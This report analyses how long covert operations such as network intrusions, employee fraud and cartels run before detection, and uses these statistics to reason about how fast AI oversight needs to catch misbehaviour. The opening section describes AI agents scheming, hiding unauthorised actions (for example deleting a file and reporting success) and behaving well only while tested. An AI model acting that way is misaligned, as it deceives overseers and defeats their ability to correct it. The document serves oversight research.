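# How Long Covert Operations Run Before Detection, and What That Implies for AI Oversight

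## What a detection lag measures, and why recorded lags mislead

A covert operation is an activity that someone conceals from the people whose job is to stop it. Investigators have recorded how long such concealment lasted for computer intruders, employees who steal from their employers, spies, price-fixing companies and secret state programmes. These records are also relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which now carry out long tasks with little supervision. One of them might do something its overseers would forbid and conceal it. The question in all these cases is how long overseers take to notice a capable actor who is hiding from them, and whether that is soon enough.

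Decades of human cases offer evidence of how long covert operations run before detection, but the recorded lags should be read with care because they leave out operations that were never found. Even for detected operations, the recorded length depends on which end date investigators used and on who revealed the operation.

### Misbehaving AI systems

A misbehaving AI system is a model that pursues something its developer or user did not authorise, without revealing it. For example, a coding agent (a model that writes and runs software on its own) meets this definition if it deletes a file against instructions and reports success without mentioning the deletion. If it reports the deletion, it has still failed, but it doesn't meet the definition because it hid nothing.

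Researchers also use a related term, "scheming". *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) defines it as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning goals that differ from the intentions or interests of a system's developers or deployers. *SchemeArena* (2026), a stress test for AI agents, uses a narrower definition that requires the agent to have a long-term goal of protecting itself or gaining power and to hide that goal deliberately. The broad definition works better for questions of timing, because an overseer needs to learn of a deleted file whatever the model's motive, and motives are hard to establish even afterwards.

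Detection speed matters because most remedies work only while harm can still be prevented. Overseers can shut a model down or cut its access to critical infrastructure, but Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that an effective emergency response may need information within hours or even minutes, whereas reports can take days, weeks or months to reach existing databases of AI incidents. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) also warns that a model capable of scheming may be difficult to deactivate even after its overseers have noticed the behaviour. Developers cannot count on catching everything in tests before release, because a model may recognise that it is probably being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave well until it is in real use.

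### From start to containment

A covert operation starts with the first hidden act, such as an intruder's first access or a thief's first false invoice. It is detected when anyone responsible for stopping it first notices it, disclosed when the public, a regulator or the victims learn of it, and contained when the actor can do no further damage. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), guidance from the American standards agency NIST, also treats detection, response and recovery as separate activities. The gaps between these stages can be long. For example, a counterintelligence service may watch a known spy for months before making an arrest.

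The detection lag is the time from the start of a covert operation to its detection. For computer intrusions, it is usually called dwell time, which Google Cloud, whose Mandiant division investigates breaches, describes as the period "from compromise to detection". The disclosure lag is the time from detection to disclosure. The time to harm is how long a hidden actor needs to do serious or irreversible damage. Security firms can measure it with red teams, staff who attack a client's systems with permission and record how long they take to reach their objectives. Detection is soon enough if the detection lag plus the time needed for containment is less than the time to harm.

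Detection is internal when the affected organisation makes the discovery and external when an outsider tells it. Detection is active when it comes from a process designed to look for wrongdoing, such as an audit, and passive when it comes from accident, confession or a call from the police. A short lag is evidence of good monitoring only if the detection was active. An insider is someone who misuses access the organisation granted, and an intruder is someone who has to break in.

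The start is usually the hardest of the four moments to date. Harrington and Wei (2017), in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us*, point out that the official start date of a cartel (a group of companies that secretly fix prices) is either the earliest date for which evidence exists or one negotiated between the defendants and the authority. That date is unlikely to be earlier than the true one, so the recorded duration tends to be too short. The start of a computer intrusion is also hard to date. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, warns that organisations which keep their activity logs for the standard 90 days may be unable to see how a long-standing intruder first got in, and Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) adds that some intruders wipe the logs.

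### Medians, means and long tails

Suppose that investigators uncover ten operations, after 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 14, 20, 35, 90 and 812 days. (These numbers, like those in the later examples, are invented.) The median, or middle value, is 12 days, halfway between the fifth and sixth values. The mean is the total of 1,000 days divided by ten, or 100 days, and nine of the ten operations were shorter than that. Statisticians say such a set has a long tail, meaning that a few values are much larger than the rest. If the longest operation had run for 8,120 days, the mean would have risen to 831 days, but the median would still be 12.

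The figure an overseer should care about depends on how the harm arrives. If every undetected day does the same amount of harm, total damage is proportional to the mean lag, and the 812-day case alone accounts for four fifths of it. If the harm comes all at once on day 30, the overseer needs to know the share of operations that last beyond day 30, which here is three in ten, although the median is well below 30 days.

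### The constant-rate model

The simplest model of detection supposes that an operation still hidden faces the same chance of discovery on each day that it continues. This chance per unit of time is the detection rate, written *h*; statisticians call it the hazard. With *h* at 0.05 per day, about 95 per cent of operations survive the first day, about 95 per cent of those survive the second, and so on. Cutting time into ever finer steps turns the repeated multiplication into an exponential curve:

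share caught by time *t* = 1 − exp(−*ht*)

The share of operations still hidden after time *t* is exp(−*ht*). It falls to one half when *ht* equals 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, so the median lag is 0.693/*h*. The mean lag is 1/*h*. When *h* is 0.05 per day, the median is about 14 days, the mean is 20 days, and overseers catch 78 per cent of operations within 30 days.

The formula gives the detection rate overseers need for a given time to harm. To catch 95 per cent of operations within 30 days, they need a rate of about 0.1 per day, which means a median lag of seven days. For any time to harm, catching 95 per cent of operations requires a median lag of less than a quarter of that time. If the median lag equals the time to harm, half the operations reach that point undetected, even before allowing time for containment.

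A constant detection rate also implies that an operation hidden for a year has the same expected time left before detection as one that began this morning. In real operations, the rate can rise as traces accumulate or fall as an intruder learns which alarms to avoid. The implication also fails for a mixture of operations that are easy and hard to detect. Under a single constant rate, the mean lag is 1.44 times the median. In the ten cases above, it is more than eight times the median, so one rate could hardly have produced them all.

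Some hidden cases are never caught, because thieves retire, cartels fall apart, and intruders copy what they came for and leave. The formula doesn't account for this, so its result approaches 100 per cent over time, as if overseers eventually caught everyone. The detection likelihood is the share of all hidden cases that are ever caught. For corporate fraud, it may be about a third. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a survey from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), says that because of concealment the true prevalence of fraud "may never be fully measurable".

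The durations of caught operations do not reveal what share of operations is caught. Suppose operations are detected at a constant rate *h*, end on their own at a constant rate *c*, and are never discovered after they end. The probability of detection is then *h*/(*h* + *c*), and the mean length of the caught operations is 1/(*h* + *c*). If *h* is 0.04 and *c* is 0.01 per day, overseers catch 80 per cent of operations, after 20 days on average. If the two rates are swapped, they catch 20 per cent, again after 20 days on average. The full distribution of lags is also the same in both cases, so an investigator who sees only the caught operations cannot use their lags to tell the two cases apart.

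Harrington and Wei derive this for cartels. Durations can be used to estimate the combined rate at which cartels end, through collapse or discovery, but the share that escapes detection could be anything from almost none to almost all. Bryant and Eckard (1991), in *Price Fixing*, had fitted an early model of this type to American prosecutions and presented their estimate of the yearly chance of indictment as a maximum. Many later writers mistook such estimates for the actual chance of getting caught, and Harrington and Wei admit that one of them had made the same mistake.

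### Caught-cases bias

Investigators can measure lags only for cases that someone found, and the resulting distortion is called caught-cases bias. Harrington and Wei show that this bias does not always make lags look too short, even though discovery cuts operations off. If all operations have the same detection rate and the same rate of ending on their own, discovery works like a random draw, so the caught cases are a fair sample of the lengths of all cases. When operations differ, the sample can be biased, and the direction of the bias depends on how they differ.

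| Group (100 operations each) | Detection rate per day | Rate of ending unaided per day | Mean length | Number caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless intruders | 0.09 | 0.01 | 10 days | 90 |
| Careful intruders | 0.0025 | 0.01 | 80 days | 20 |
| Short-lived frauds | 0.01 | 0.09 | 10 days | 10 |
| Durable frauds | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 80 days | 80 |

The 200 intrusions and the 200 frauds both last 45 days on average. Careless intruders account for 90 of the 110 intrusions caught, so the recorded average for intrusions is 23 days, about half the true average. Most of the short-lived frauds end before anyone notices them, so the recorded average for frauds is 72 days.

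These groups differ widely so that the effect is easy to see. Harrington and Wei tried 81 combinations of assumed rates for cartels, and the error stayed below 20 per cent in most of them and reached about 34 per cent at worst. For other hidden actors, the error depends on how much they vary in skill. Skill at hiding lengthens an operation and also keeps it out of the record, so where a few actors hide much better than the rest, the caught cases are a poor guide to those few.

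### Operations still running when the count ends

If the ten operations from before all start on the same day, investigators compiling figures on day 60 will have eight cases, with a mean lag of about 12 days and a median of 9. The two longest operations are missing because they are still running undetected.

Medical researchers often face a milder version of this problem. When a patient leaves a study early, the researchers still have the patient's record and can note that the event had not happened by a certain day. Statisticians call this censoring. If the investigators had known of the two running operations, they could have entered both as "longer than 60 days" and recovered the true median of 12 days. But a covert operation normally enters the data only when it is detected, so undetected operations are missing altogether. *Efficient Learning of Survival Analysis Models Under Outcome-Dependent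 Truncation and Censoring* (2026) distinguishes this problem, called truncation, from censoring. In *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases*, Charniga, Park and colleagues (2024) warn that truncation leads to underestimates of the average delay, and that dropping known but unfinished cases causes the same error.

Analysts can correct for the missing long lags by dividing the probability of each observed lag by the probability that a lag is short enough to appear by the closing date. But that second probability depends on the length of the distribution's tail, which nobody has observed. *Accurate Evaluation of Quickest Changepoint Detectors via Non-parametric Survival Analysis* (2026) reports a similar limit for automated detectors. If alarms can come after recording stops, nobody can estimate the average time to a false alarm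 without either bias or further assumptions.

Growth makes recorded lags even more misleading. Charniga and colleagues note that in a spreading epidemic, recent infections make up a large share of the data, and these can only have produced short delays so far. Suppose that half of all operations last one month and half last thirteen, and that the number of new operations doubles every year. Among those that end in a given month, the short ones began when starts were twice as common, so they outnumber the long ones two to one. The recorded average is therefore five months, while the true average is seven. Records of AI misbehaviour will also understate the average lag for as long as the use of AI keeps growing.

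### Actors who announce themselves

Some lags are short because the actor chose to reveal the operation. Ransomware gangs lock or steal a victim's files and then demand payment, and victims often learn of the intrusion from the demand. Mandiant counts such "adversary notification" separately from internal and external detection, and Google Cloud names ransomware among the factors that shorten dwell times.

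If six of a year's ten intrusions are by extortionists who announce themselves on day 5, and four are by spies whom the defenders find on day 200, the median lag is 5 days. If the next year brings four extortionists and six spies with the same lags, the median is 200 days, although the defenders have become neither better nor worse. Nor were the five-day lags a success for the defenders, because extortionists announce themselves only after the harm is done, once the files are locked or stolen. An AI system that conceals what it is doing would not announce itself to demand a ransom, so the dwell times of spies are a closer comparison for it than a median taken over all intruders.

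## Incident records: how long intruders stay in computer networks

Mandiant has published dwell times from its own investigations for more than a decade. The median fell from 416 days in 2011 to 14 days in 2025. Better detection explains only part of that fall, and the median for espionage intrusions is still about four months.

### How Mandiant compiles its figures

Organisations hire Mandiant to investigate break-ins. Its investigators work back through logs, files and other traces to the earliest sign of the intruder, and count the days from then until someone noticed. The yearly figure is the median of these counts. The 2026 edition draws on more than 500,000 hours the firm spent investigating targeted attacks in 2025.

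SecurityWeek's *The Battle Continues* cautions that the figures are not complete global statistics, because the sample consists of Mandiant's clients. The figures leave out organisations that handle a break-in on their own and those that never notice one.

Each case counts towards the year it was investigated, regardless of when the intrusion began. If defenders search harder and find ten three-year-old intrusions, that year's median goes up, even though the defenders have improved. The reporting periods also vary in length. The figure for 2021 in Mandiant's *M-Trends 2022* (2022) covers fifteen months, from October 2020 to December 2021.

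### Dwell times in 2025

The overall median stay rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025. Mandiant attributes the rise largely to cyber espionage and to North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities to earn money for their government. Each kind of case had a median of 122 days. The IT workers are insiders, and several of them went unnoticed for more than a year, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

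Intrusions that used BRICKSTORM, a program that maintains hidden access to a network, lasted even longer. Their mean length was 393 days, which is not directly comparable with the medians.

The mix of intruders changed between the two years. Espionage groups made up 16 per cent of the groups that Mandiant observed in 2025, up from 8 per cent, while the share of financially motivated groups fell from 55 to 41 per cent. Some groups break into many more organisations than others, so the shares of intrusions may differ. Still, a shift towards espionage would by itself raise the median stay. Kutscher offers a second reason, that intruders have become better at evading defences.

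Spies stay in networks longer partly because they choose to hide in routers and similar equipment. Most monitoring software runs on laptops and servers and cannot run on these devices. Kutscher names two groups that deliberately target such equipment. Help Net Security reports that one of them, which targeted telecommunications companies, behaves much like Salt Typhoon, a publicly known hacking group.

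Under the constant-rate model, a median of 122 days corresponds to a detection rate of about 0.6 per cent per day. At that rate, defenders would find 4 per cent of spies within a week and 16 per cent within 30 days.

The model does not fit all intruders as a single group. The overall median in 2023 was 10 days. SecurityWeek reports that 43 per cent of that year's intrusions lasted a week or less, while 6 per cent fell into a band extending up to five years. That band appears to start no earlier than six months. With a single constant rate and a median of 10 days, fewer than one intrusion in 100,000 would last six months. The overall median therefore combines short intrusions by criminals with long ones by spies, and is a poor guide to how long either group stays.

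### Who noticed the intrusion

Mandiant also records how each victim found out. Kutscher (2025), in *M-Trends 2025*, gives the median for each route in 2024.

| How the victim found out | Share of cases, 2024 | Median dwell time, 2024 | Share of cases, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own staff or systems | 43% | 10 days | 52% |
| An outside body | 43% | 26 days | 34% |
| The intruder | 14% | 5 days | 14% |

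An outside body can warn a victim only about an intrusion the victim has not yet found, so the cases left for outsiders to report are already older and better hidden. The gap between 10 and 26 days therefore does not mean that outsiders are slower at spotting intruders.

Help Net Security reports that the median time to detection in 2025 was about 9 days when victims discovered the intrusion themselves and 25 days when they were notified externally. It gives the external figure for 2024 as 11 days, which probably includes cases where the intruders themselves notified the victim, since the median for outside bodies alone was 26 days that year. Victims who discovered intrusions themselves did so slightly faster in 2025 than in 2024. If the 25-day figure also includes notices from intruders, the whole rise in the overall median in 2025 came from intrusions that victims did not discover themselves.

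Internal detection can still come too late. According to Mandiant figures quoted by TechTarget, ransomware victims in 2023 who noticed the intrusion themselves took six days to do so, while those who heard from someone else found out in five. If internal monitoring had usually caught these gangs before they struck, the first group should have found out sooner than the second. Some victims in the first group may have noticed only when they found their files locked.

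Intruders also announce themselves in crimes other than ransomware. Ransomware accounted for 13 per cent of Mandiant's cases in 2025, and the victim heard from the intruder in 44 per cent of those, or about 6 per cent of all cases. Intruders gave notice in 14 per cent of all cases, so more than half of the notices must have come from other intruders, such as thieves who copy documents and threaten to publish them. Excluding ransomware therefore leaves in some short lags that the intruder chose to end.

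### Why the median fell

Urgent Communications' *Global dwell time drops as ransomware attacks accelerate* (2021) gives Mandiant's median dwell times for 2011, 2019 and 2020, and SecurityWeek gives the 2015 median. The later figures come from Mandiant and Google Cloud.

| Year of cases | Median dwell time | Ransomware's share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 days | |
| 2015 | 146 days | |
| 2019 | 56 days | 14% |
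| 2020 | 24 days | 25% |
| 2021 | 21 days | |
| 2022 | 16 days | 18% |
| 2023 | 10 days | 23% |
| 2024 | 11 days | |
| 2025 | 14 days | 13% |

Ransomware gangs account for part of the fall because they announce themselves to their victims. When Mandiant reported the drop to 10 days in 2023, Security Boulevard's *Reading the Mandiant M-Trends 2024* (2024) said detection had improved because "the attacker helped a bit more".

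Ransomware cannot explain the fall in dwell times before 2020. It made up 14 per cent of cases in 2019. Even if all of those cases were short, excluding them would only move the median from the 50th to the 57th percentile of all cases. For ransomware to account for the whole drop since 2011, dwell times would have to rise from 56 days at the 50th percentile to 416 days at the 57th.

Ransomware had a much larger effect on the overall median in 2020. The median stay was 5 days for ransomware and 45 days for other intrusions, and 24 days for all cases together. But the other intrusions also became shorter. Their median in 2019 must have been at least 56 days, the median for all cases that year, because leaving out short cases can only raise a median. It therefore fell by at least 11 days in a year.

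A rough calculation for 2023 also attributes only part of the fall in the median time to detection to ransomware. Google Cloud's *Mandiant Unveils M-Trends 2023 Report* (2023) put the overall median for 2022 at 16 days. Ransomware then made up 18 per cent of cases, with a median of 9 days. If an undetected intrusion of either kind had the same chance of being detected each day, however long it had lasted, the median for intrusions without ransomware was about 18 days. In 2023 ransomware rose to 23 per cent of cases and its median fell to 5 days. If nothing else had changed, the overall median would have fallen to about 13 days. It fell to 10, so ransomware explains roughly half of that year's fall. Its share would be somewhat larger if the other intrusions had a longer tail than this calculation assumes.

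The faster ransomware cases may not reflect better defences either. Nick Richard, a senior manager at Mandiant, told TechTarget that the gangs were trying to speed up their attacks to get ahead of defenders.

The best evidence that defenders improved is the share of victims who discovered the intrusion themselves. It was 37 per cent in 2022, 46 per cent in 2023, 43 per cent in 2024 and 52 per cent in 2025. Ransomware tends to lower this share because the attackers often tell victims about the intrusion. SecurityWeek calculates that without ransomware, internal detection in 2023 would have been 50 per cent instead of 46. A decline in ransomware could therefore explain part of the 15-point rise from 2022 to 2025, but a four-point correction is too small to explain all of it.

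A change in Mandiant's clients could also have lowered the median. If the firm's early clients were mostly victims of spies and its later ones mostly victims of ordinary criminals, dwell times would have fallen even if no one got better at detection. The yearly medians cannot rule this out, but other firms' records give an idea of how much a firm's mix of clients affects its median.

### What other firms found

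Trustwave, another security firm, reported a median of 80.5 days for 2015, when Mandiant's was 146. Both firms measured the time from intrusion to detection, and the difference in their victims alone nearly doubled the figure. Trustwave's median fell to 49 days in 2016, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Median Dwell Time for Hackers Drops to 49 Days* (2017). A decline at a second firm makes it less likely that Mandiant's long decline came only from a change in its clients. Trustwave also found the same gap between internal detection, at 16 days, and external detection, at 65.

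Trends reported by different firms can also move in opposite directions. Sophos (2022) reported that the median dwell time in its cases rose from 11 days in 2020 to 15 in 2021, while Mandiant's median fell from 24 to 21. Intruders stayed longer in small organisations, averaging about 51 days in those with 250 employees or fewer. A firm that takes on more small clients could therefore report longer dwell times even if every client's defences stayed the same.

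Sophos blamed the rise on access brokers, criminals who break into a network, keep quiet while they work out what it is worth, and sell the access to someone else. When a broker is involved, dwell time can be measured from the broker's first access or from the buyer's arrival. Measuring from the buyer's arrival omits the weeks before it, when the intruder may have done little except wait but the victim could have stopped the attack.

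A firm's data sources can also change. Sophos (2025) explains that its reports at first used only cases from its incident response service, which helps organisations after an attack, and later added cases from customers whose systems it monitors continuously. Lags are probably shorter among monitored customers, because someone is already watching when the intruder arrives. Adding these customers could therefore lower the median lag even if no organisation became safer.

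### Whether discovery came in time

Mandiant's red teams need five to seven days on average to reach their objectives, according to Google Cloud. In 2023, 57 per cent of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated lasted longer than a week. The other 43 per cent include cases in which a ransomware gang had already completed its attack and sent a demand. So fewer than 43 per cent of victims noticed an intruder before a competent attacker would have had time to reach its objectives.

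The time to harm can be far shorter than a week. In 9 per cent of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, one group broke in and passed the access to another. The median time from break-in to handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Help Net Security describes a 2025 case in which the second group became active about 70 minutes after the first infection and later destroyed the victim's backups and locked its systems. The defenders would have had to respond to a seemingly minor alert within the hour to prevent this.

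In another campaign, the intruders revealed the theft themselves. They broke into companies that used Oracle's E-Business Suite, a package of business software, and Mandiant found evidence of successful attacks as early as August 2025. In September the intruders, who claimed to belong to an extortion gang called CL0P, emailed victims, saying they had stolen documents from them. For any company that had noticed nothing until then, the dwell time was a few weeks, which is short compared with espionage campaigns. But the theft was already complete, and the company learned of it from the intruders rather than from its own monitoring.

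Faster detection may not lead to faster containment. In Trustwave's data, the median time to detection fell by more than 31 days between 2015 and 2016, but the time from intrusion to containment stayed almost the same.

### The longest intrusions are the hardest to date

If an organisation with the standard 90 days of logs discovers an intruder on day 393 of the intrusion, its oldest log entry dates from day 303. Unless other evidence has survived, investigators can say only that the intrusion lasted at least 90 days.

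This hardly affects the overall median of 14 days, because an intrusion of 393 days recorded as 90 is still above it. The espionage median of 122 days is more sensitive to the error. The same intrusion would move from above that median to below it, and enough such errors would make the median too low.

The average for BRICKSTORM has a similar weakness. Mandiant must have had traces much older than 90 days in at least some cases to get an average of 393 days. If it dated the other intrusions from their oldest surviving trace, the true average is higher. If it left those cases out, the average covers only victims with unusually good records, who may have taken more or less time than the others to find their intruders.

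Intrusions are even harder to date on the equipment that spies prefer. Routers and similar devices have little storage, and Mandiant says that investigators often cannot examine their files in the usual way. Some intruders also wipe logs and disguise the changes they make to files. The intruders who take most care to avoid detection are therefore likely to leave the least evidence of when they arrived, so estimates of how long intruders stayed are probably least accurate in the cases that matter most to an overseer.

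Mandiant advises organisations to copy logs immediately to a central store that an intruder on the original device cannot wipe, and to keep administrative logs from network equipment for at least a year. But a year of logs would miss the first four weeks of an average-length BRICKSTORM intrusion, including the break-in. Without records of those weeks, the victim may be unable to establish how much the intruder took. Mandiant warns that the victim may then have to assume the worst case and disclose it.

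## Investigators' surveys: how long workplace fraud lasts

Half of the frauds by employees against their employers in *Occupational Fraud 2026* lasted a year or more before anyone noticed. That median is about three times the one for espionage in Mandiant's cases. ACFE collected the report's 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. The time to detection varied greatly with the perpetrator's rank, but hardly at all with the number of accomplices.

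### How ACFE collects its cases

Between July and September 2025, ACFE asked certified fraud examiners to describe the largest workplace fraud they had investigated since January 2024. The culprit had to work for the victim, the investigation had to be complete, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who was responsible. ACFE received 10,276 responses and could use 2,402. The reported durations measure the time from the start of a fraud to its detection.

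The sample leaves out frauds that nobody caught, which may be the majority at large companies. It also leaves out frauds that organisations handled quietly, without an examiner, and those whose culprit nobody identified. Some of these culprits probably concealed their fraud better than the thieves in the sample.

Asking only for the largest case also biases the sample towards longer frauds, because larger frauds tend to last longer. Some 29 per cent of the examiners had investigated more than 20 frauds in the previous two years, but each could submit only one. The median for all investigated frauds is therefore probably less than 12 months. Short frauds by slow thieves are especially likely to be missing, because someone who takes $1,000 a month may need years to become an examiner's largest case, while someone who takes $50,000 a month can do so within weeks.

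### The distribution of lags

The table sets ACFE's figures beside the shares that a constant detection rate would produce if the median were 12 months.

| Time to detection | Share of cases | Share under a constant rate | Median loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months or less | 33% | 29% | $40,000 |
| 7–12 months | 23% | 21% | $100,000 |
| 13–18 months | 9% | 15% | $150,000 |
| 19–24 months | 13% | 10% | $168,000 |
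| 25–36 months | 9% | 13% | $250,000 |
| 37–48 months | 4% | 6% | $429,000 |
| 49–60 months | 4% | 3% | $800,000 |
| More than 60 months | 5% | 3% | $1,115,000 |

A single detection rate of about 6 per cent a month describes these frauds fairly well, whereas no single rate came close to describing computer intrusions. We cannot tell from this fit how many frauds are never detected.

Some of the mismatch probably comes from rounding. More frauds fall in the band ending at 24 months than in the one ending at 18, which would happen if examiners often wrote "two years" for anything close to it. They probably round to one year as well, so two groups of frauds can share a median of 12 months even if those in one group typically last somewhat longer.

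In every band, the loss divided by the approximate length of the fraud is between $8,000 and $15,000 a month. Each undetected day of workplace fraud therefore does roughly the same harm, so the total damage depends on the mean lag before detection. The bands imply a mean of roughly a year and a half.

Other samples give much longer averages. The domain-b article *Fraud in Asia takes longest to detect* (2011) reports on a survey of 348 cases by the accounting firm KPMG, in which the average time to detection ranged from 3.7 years in Western Europe to five years in Asia. Even the Western European average is more than twice the mean implied by ACFE's data, so the choice of mean or median explains only part of the difference. The rest must come from differences between the cases or from changes since 2011.

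Duration also varies by type of fraud. In ACFE's 2026 data, the median was 9 months for thefts of cash kept on the premises, 18 months for false expense claims, and 24 months for financial statement fraud, in which someone deliberately misstates the organisation's accounts. Financial statement fraud also had the largest median loss, at $1 million, but ACFE measures that loss by the size of the misstatement, which may be far more than anyone stole.

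### Senior people take longer to catch

ACFE's *2020 Report to the Nations*, *Occupational Fraud 2022* and *Occupational Fraud 2024* give the same breakdowns as the latest edition, so readers can check whether a pattern persists.

| Median lag in months, by edition | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 12 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Manager | 18 | 16 | 18 | 14 |
| Owner or executive | 24 | 18 | 24 | 23 |
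| One culprit | 14 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Two culprits | 14 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Three or more culprits | 15 | 12 | 14 | 12 |

Frauds by owners and executives lasted longest in all four editions. Under the constant-rate model, the 2026 medians correspond to a monthly chance of detection of about 8 per cent for employees, 5 per cent for managers and 3 per cent for owners and executives.

Differences in rank could also explain why so many frauds last more than five years. If all frauds had the same detection rate, 3 per cent would be expected to last that long. With a separate rate for each rank, the expected share rises to 5 per cent, which matches ACFE's data. On this calculation, owners and executives commit about half of the frauds that last more than five years, but only 16 per cent of all frauds.

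The median loss was $475,000 for owners and executives and $50,000 for employees. Owners' and executives' frauds lasted about three times as long before detection and took money about three times as fast, which together account for the gap. Because senior people steal faster, even their short frauds can be large enough to enter the sample, while many short frauds by employees are too small. The true difference in lag may therefore be larger than the table shows.

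KPMG (2023) offers two explanations for the longer lags. Senior people can often evade or override the controls that would expose them, and they can intimidate staff who might otherwise report or investigate them. ACFE's data support the second explanation better than the first. Examiners named the override of existing controls as the main weakness in about a fifth of cases at every rank, although they may have undercounted overrides by executives because they could name only one main weakness per case. They blamed a poor example from the top in a fifth of executives' cases, but this was not among the three leading weaknesses for managers or employees. Frauds by people known for bullying or intimidation lasted a median of 24 months, twice the overall median.

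Senior people also commit different kinds of fraud. A fifth of the culprits in executive and upper management took part in financial statement fraud, compared with 6 per cent of all culprits, and 29 per cent made false expense claims, compared with 13 per cent. Both types last longer than average, so part of the effect of rank on duration may come from the opportunities a senior job offers.

Two other studies link authority to the size of a fraud, though neither reports how long the frauds lasted. *Thieves from within*, a regression analysis of ACFE's 2006 survey in Canada, tested several characteristics of culprits together. Rank and the presence of accomplices had a statistically significant effect on losses, but gender and education no longer did. In KPMG's *Global profiles of the fraudster* (2025), 49 per cent of the frauds by people with unlimited authority exceeded $1 million, compared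 with 12 per cent of those by people with limited authority.

### Accomplices make little difference to the lag

Each extra accomplice might confess, boast or make a mistake. If each participant gave the fraud away independently, at the same rate as a lone thief, a three-person fraud would have a median lag of 4 months instead of 12. But in ACFE's 2026 data, the median was 12 months whether one, two, or three or more people took part. Earlier editions show at most a slightly longer lag for the largest groups.

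Accomplices may also help to hide a fraud, which could offset the added risk of exposure. ACFE suggests that people working together can get around controls more easily, for example because one can approve what another has falsified. The median loss was $324,000 for groups of three or more, compared with $55,000 for lone thieves.

The equal medians are weaker evidence than they look. Rounding to 12 months may hide a modest difference, and examiners can count only the accomplices they identified. Groups and lone culprits also tend to commit different types of fraud. About 62 per cent of corruption cases involved more than one culprit, because bribery requires someone to pay the bribe. The survey therefore cannot show what would happen if a lone thief recruited two helpers for the same scheme. Still, it is evidence against the view that larger groups are always caught sooner, at least for the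 small groups typical of workplace fraud. In KPMG's survey, 71 per cent of the culprits who worked with others had between two and five collaborators.

### Who finds fraud, and how soon

| How the fraud came to light | Share of cases, 2026 | Median lag in months, 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tip | 43% | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Internal audit | 15% | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Management review | 13% | 12 | 14 | 12 |
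| Document examination | 5% | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Account reconciliation | 5% | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Accident | 4% | 23 | 18 | 12 |
| Automated monitoring of transactions or data | 3% | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Surveillance | 2% | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| External audit | 2% | 20 | 18 | 18 |
| Notification by police | 2% | 18 | 24 | 24 |
| Confession | 1% | 14 | 21 | 14 |

Tips exposed more frauds than any other source. Employees supplied 55 per cent of the tips, so they exposed about 24 per cent of all frauds, eight times as many as automated monitoring did. Customers and suppliers provided most of the other tips whose source ACFE could identify. In KPMG's survey, tip-offs exposed a similar share of frauds, 45 per cent.

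Automated monitoring found few frauds, though it is common. In ACFE's *2026 Anti-Fraud Technology Benchmarking Report* (2026), 82 per cent of organisations used at least one kind of data analysis against fraud. Among the victims in the main survey, 49 per cent had proactive data monitoring when the fraud took place. If all the automated detections came from those organisations, monitoring was first to detect about 6 per cent of their frauds. This figure may understate how much monitoring catches, because the survey covers each examiner's largest case, and a theft stopped at the first false invoice is too small to qualify.

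ACFE concludes that active methods can find fraud up to four times faster than passive ones, and the median lag is 6 months for surveillance and 24 for police notification, a fourfold gap. But a method's median lag is a poor measure of how quickly it works. If all frauds were alike, and each month tips exposed 4 per cent of those still hidden and monitoring exposed 1 per cent, tips would find four times as many frauds, but the median lag would be about 14 months for both methods. Both draw on the same shrinking pool of hidden frauds, so monitoring would account for the same share of discoveries in month 20 as in month 2.

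The medians must therefore differ because the methods find different frauds, or because each method's chance of finding a fraud changes over time. A monitoring system that recognises a few obvious patterns will quickly catch the frauds that fit them and miss the rest indefinitely, so its median lag will be short however many it misses. The police tend to hear of frauds that have already escaped the victim's own checks, which would explain their long lag even if they act quickly.

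Some of the medians also rest on few cases. ACFE's breakdown of losses by detection method includes 34 frauds found by surveillance, 32 by police notification and 16 by confession. The median duration of frauds discovered by accident fell from 23 months to 12 in two editions, which makes it hard to treat passive detection as uniformly slow. The medians for surveillance and automated monitoring have barely changed.

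### Do reporting channels shorten frauds?

Organisations with a formal reporting channel, such as a telephone hotline or a web form, had a median lag of 11 months in the 2026 edition, compared with 17 months for those without one. (A second table in the same edition gives 12 months instead of 11.) The medians were 12 and 18 months in both the 2020 and 2022 editions.

A channel could produce such a gap by bringing in more tips. In the 2022 data, tips exposed 47 per cent of the frauds at organisations with a channel and 31 per cent at those without. If all other methods worked equally well in both groups and detection rates were constant, the extra tips would cut a median of 18 months to about 14. The remaining two months of the gap would have to come from other differences between the organisations.

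One such difference is size. In 2026, 85 per cent of victims with at least 100 employees had a channel, compared with 24 per cent of smaller ones. Small organisations therefore made up about three fifths of the victims without a channel and less than a tenth of those with one. In ACFE's 2022 figures, frauds lasted 16 months in small organisations and 12 in larger ones. Some of the apparent benefit of a channel may come from having more colleagues to notice a theft, or more money to spend on other controls.

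Other controls show the same pattern. Victims with a code of conduct had a median lag of 12 months, compared with 18 for those without one. This gap is slightly larger than the one ACFE's table gives for a reporting channel, even though a code of conduct detects nothing by itself. A likely reason is that well-run organisations adopt codes, channels and audits together, and would catch fraud sooner than badly run ones even without any one of them.

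ACFE says only that the controls in its survey are "associated with" quicker detection. Frauds lasted a median of 8 months in organisations that used surprise audits and 16 months in those that did not, the largest proportional difference for any control. For management review, the medians were 10 and 18 months. Both controls could plausibly help organisations detect fraud sooner, but only trials that assign audits at random can separate the effect of audits from that of good management.

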